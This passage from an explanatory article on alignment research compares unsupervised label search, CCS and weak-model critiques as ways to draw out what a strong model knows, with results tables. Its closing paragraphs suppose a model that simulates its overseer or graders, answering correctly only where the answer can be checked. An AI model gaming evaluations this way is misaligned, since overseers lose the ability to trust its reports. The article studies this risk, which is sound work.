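The sum measures how well the model predicts each label $y_i$ from the example $x_i$ and all the other labelled examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one problem as correct, and $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

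The search starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. At each step, the algorithm picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradiction this creates. It keeps the change if the score rises and sometimes keeps it if the score falls, but does the latter less often as the search goes on. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

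The separate repair step matters because predictability dominates the score. Suppose better labels raise the model's confidence in each of four examples from 60% to 90%. With $\alpha$ at its usual starting value of 50, the score rises by about 81 points, whereas a contradictory pair lowers it by at most 2.

The table shows percentage accuracy on new examples for Llama models. The CCS column uses the best layer and the better of the two possible assignments.

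| Task | Model's own labels | Correct labels | Ordinary human labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | – | 63.0 |
| Checking mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 | – | 67.0 |
| Choosing the better response (Alpaca) | 68.0 | – | 65.5 | 53.0 |

The method also worked on a task where models far outperform people. People shown two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, identified the man's about 60% of the time. The model was right 80% of the time with its own labels, the same as with correct ones. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained on high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

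When the researchers secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, the model's labels did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem does not involve the sun. The method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model, and Wen and colleagues say that people still have to check whether the model is applying the intended one.

A consistent falsehood could also pass this test. "What a typical person would believe" is a single concept, and a model trained on human writing can probably predict it well. In the vault, labeling every undetectably tampered scene as safe creates no contradiction. The TruthfulQA result is good evidence that the test can select the truth over popular belief, since popular belief is often wrong on TruthfulQA's questions. But people have published the correct answers to those questions many times, and no one has published a fact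 that only the model has worked out.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats this method and debate as ways of finding the behaviour that is most likely as a whole under a pretrained model. The search uses no labels, but the paper calls the complete process semi-supervised because pretraining has already supplied information. An error repeated consistently in the training text would also be coherent.

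### Critiques from a weaker model

A weak overseer may be able to help a strong model use its knowledge without labelling anything. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which strong models behaved as intended only on prompts that their weak supervisor understood. They therefore ask the weak model only to critique the strong model's answer, for instance by saying that a condition is missing. The strong model then revises its answer.

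| Task | Strong and weak model | Strong model alone | After weak critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | Phi-4 14B, Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Phi-4 14B, Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-1.7B | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The gain was large only for instruction following, where the critic can compare the response with the requirements in the prompt. In science, where a critic is more likely to lack a relevant fact, the gain was 1.5 points. In mathematics, it was two more problems out of 60.

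Jin and colleagues emphasise larger gains in pass@16 (at least one right answer in 16 attempts), which rose from 83.8% to 90.4% on the science questions. But on four-option questions, 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time. The study also doesn't test the strong model revising its answer without a critique, so some of the improvement may come from the second attempt alone.

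A bad critique can undo the benefit. The researchers took critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and reused them on other answers to the same question. With these critiques, the strong model's pass@16 on science was slightly lower than with no critique.

Strong models were also trained to answer as if they had received a good critique. For each question, the teacher was the strong model with the critique, and the student was the same model without it. Average instruction-following accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions held back from training, a smaller Qwen model's accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth.

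This training used a critique only if the revised answer was correct, so whoever filtered the critiques had to know the correct answers, even though the critic didn't have to. If nobody knows the answers, developers could still use critiques when the model answers, but they would have no way to filter out the misleading ones.

### What the strong model doesn't know

Even a perfect direct translator can report only what the model believes. Suppose an overseer lacks a fact it needs in 20 of 100 cases, and the strong model knows that fact in 14 of the 20. Perfect elicitation could supply the fact in those 14 cases but not in the other 6. If the strong model has wrongly stored 12 May as the chemist's birthday, its honest answer is still 12 May, and a probe would confirm only that the model believes it.

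An honest answer can also be little more than a guess. Friedl and colleagues call a model honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable. A model that thinks 12 May has a 10% chance of being the correct date, and every other date has less, would be honest to say "12 May", although it expects to be wrong. An overseer therefore needs the model's confidence as well as its answer.

To find out whether a method works, researchers need cases where they know the answer and the overseer doesn't, as in sandwiching. Such cases can expose a reporter that simulates the overseer, because it will repeat the overseer's mistakes. If a method gets the right answer in all of 100 such cases, its error rate on similar cases is probably below about 3%. But cases that no human can check may not be similar. A model might also simulate the researchers who mark its answers instead of the overseer. It would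 then be right on every question where the researchers know the answer, and they could not tell from the test how it answers the rest.
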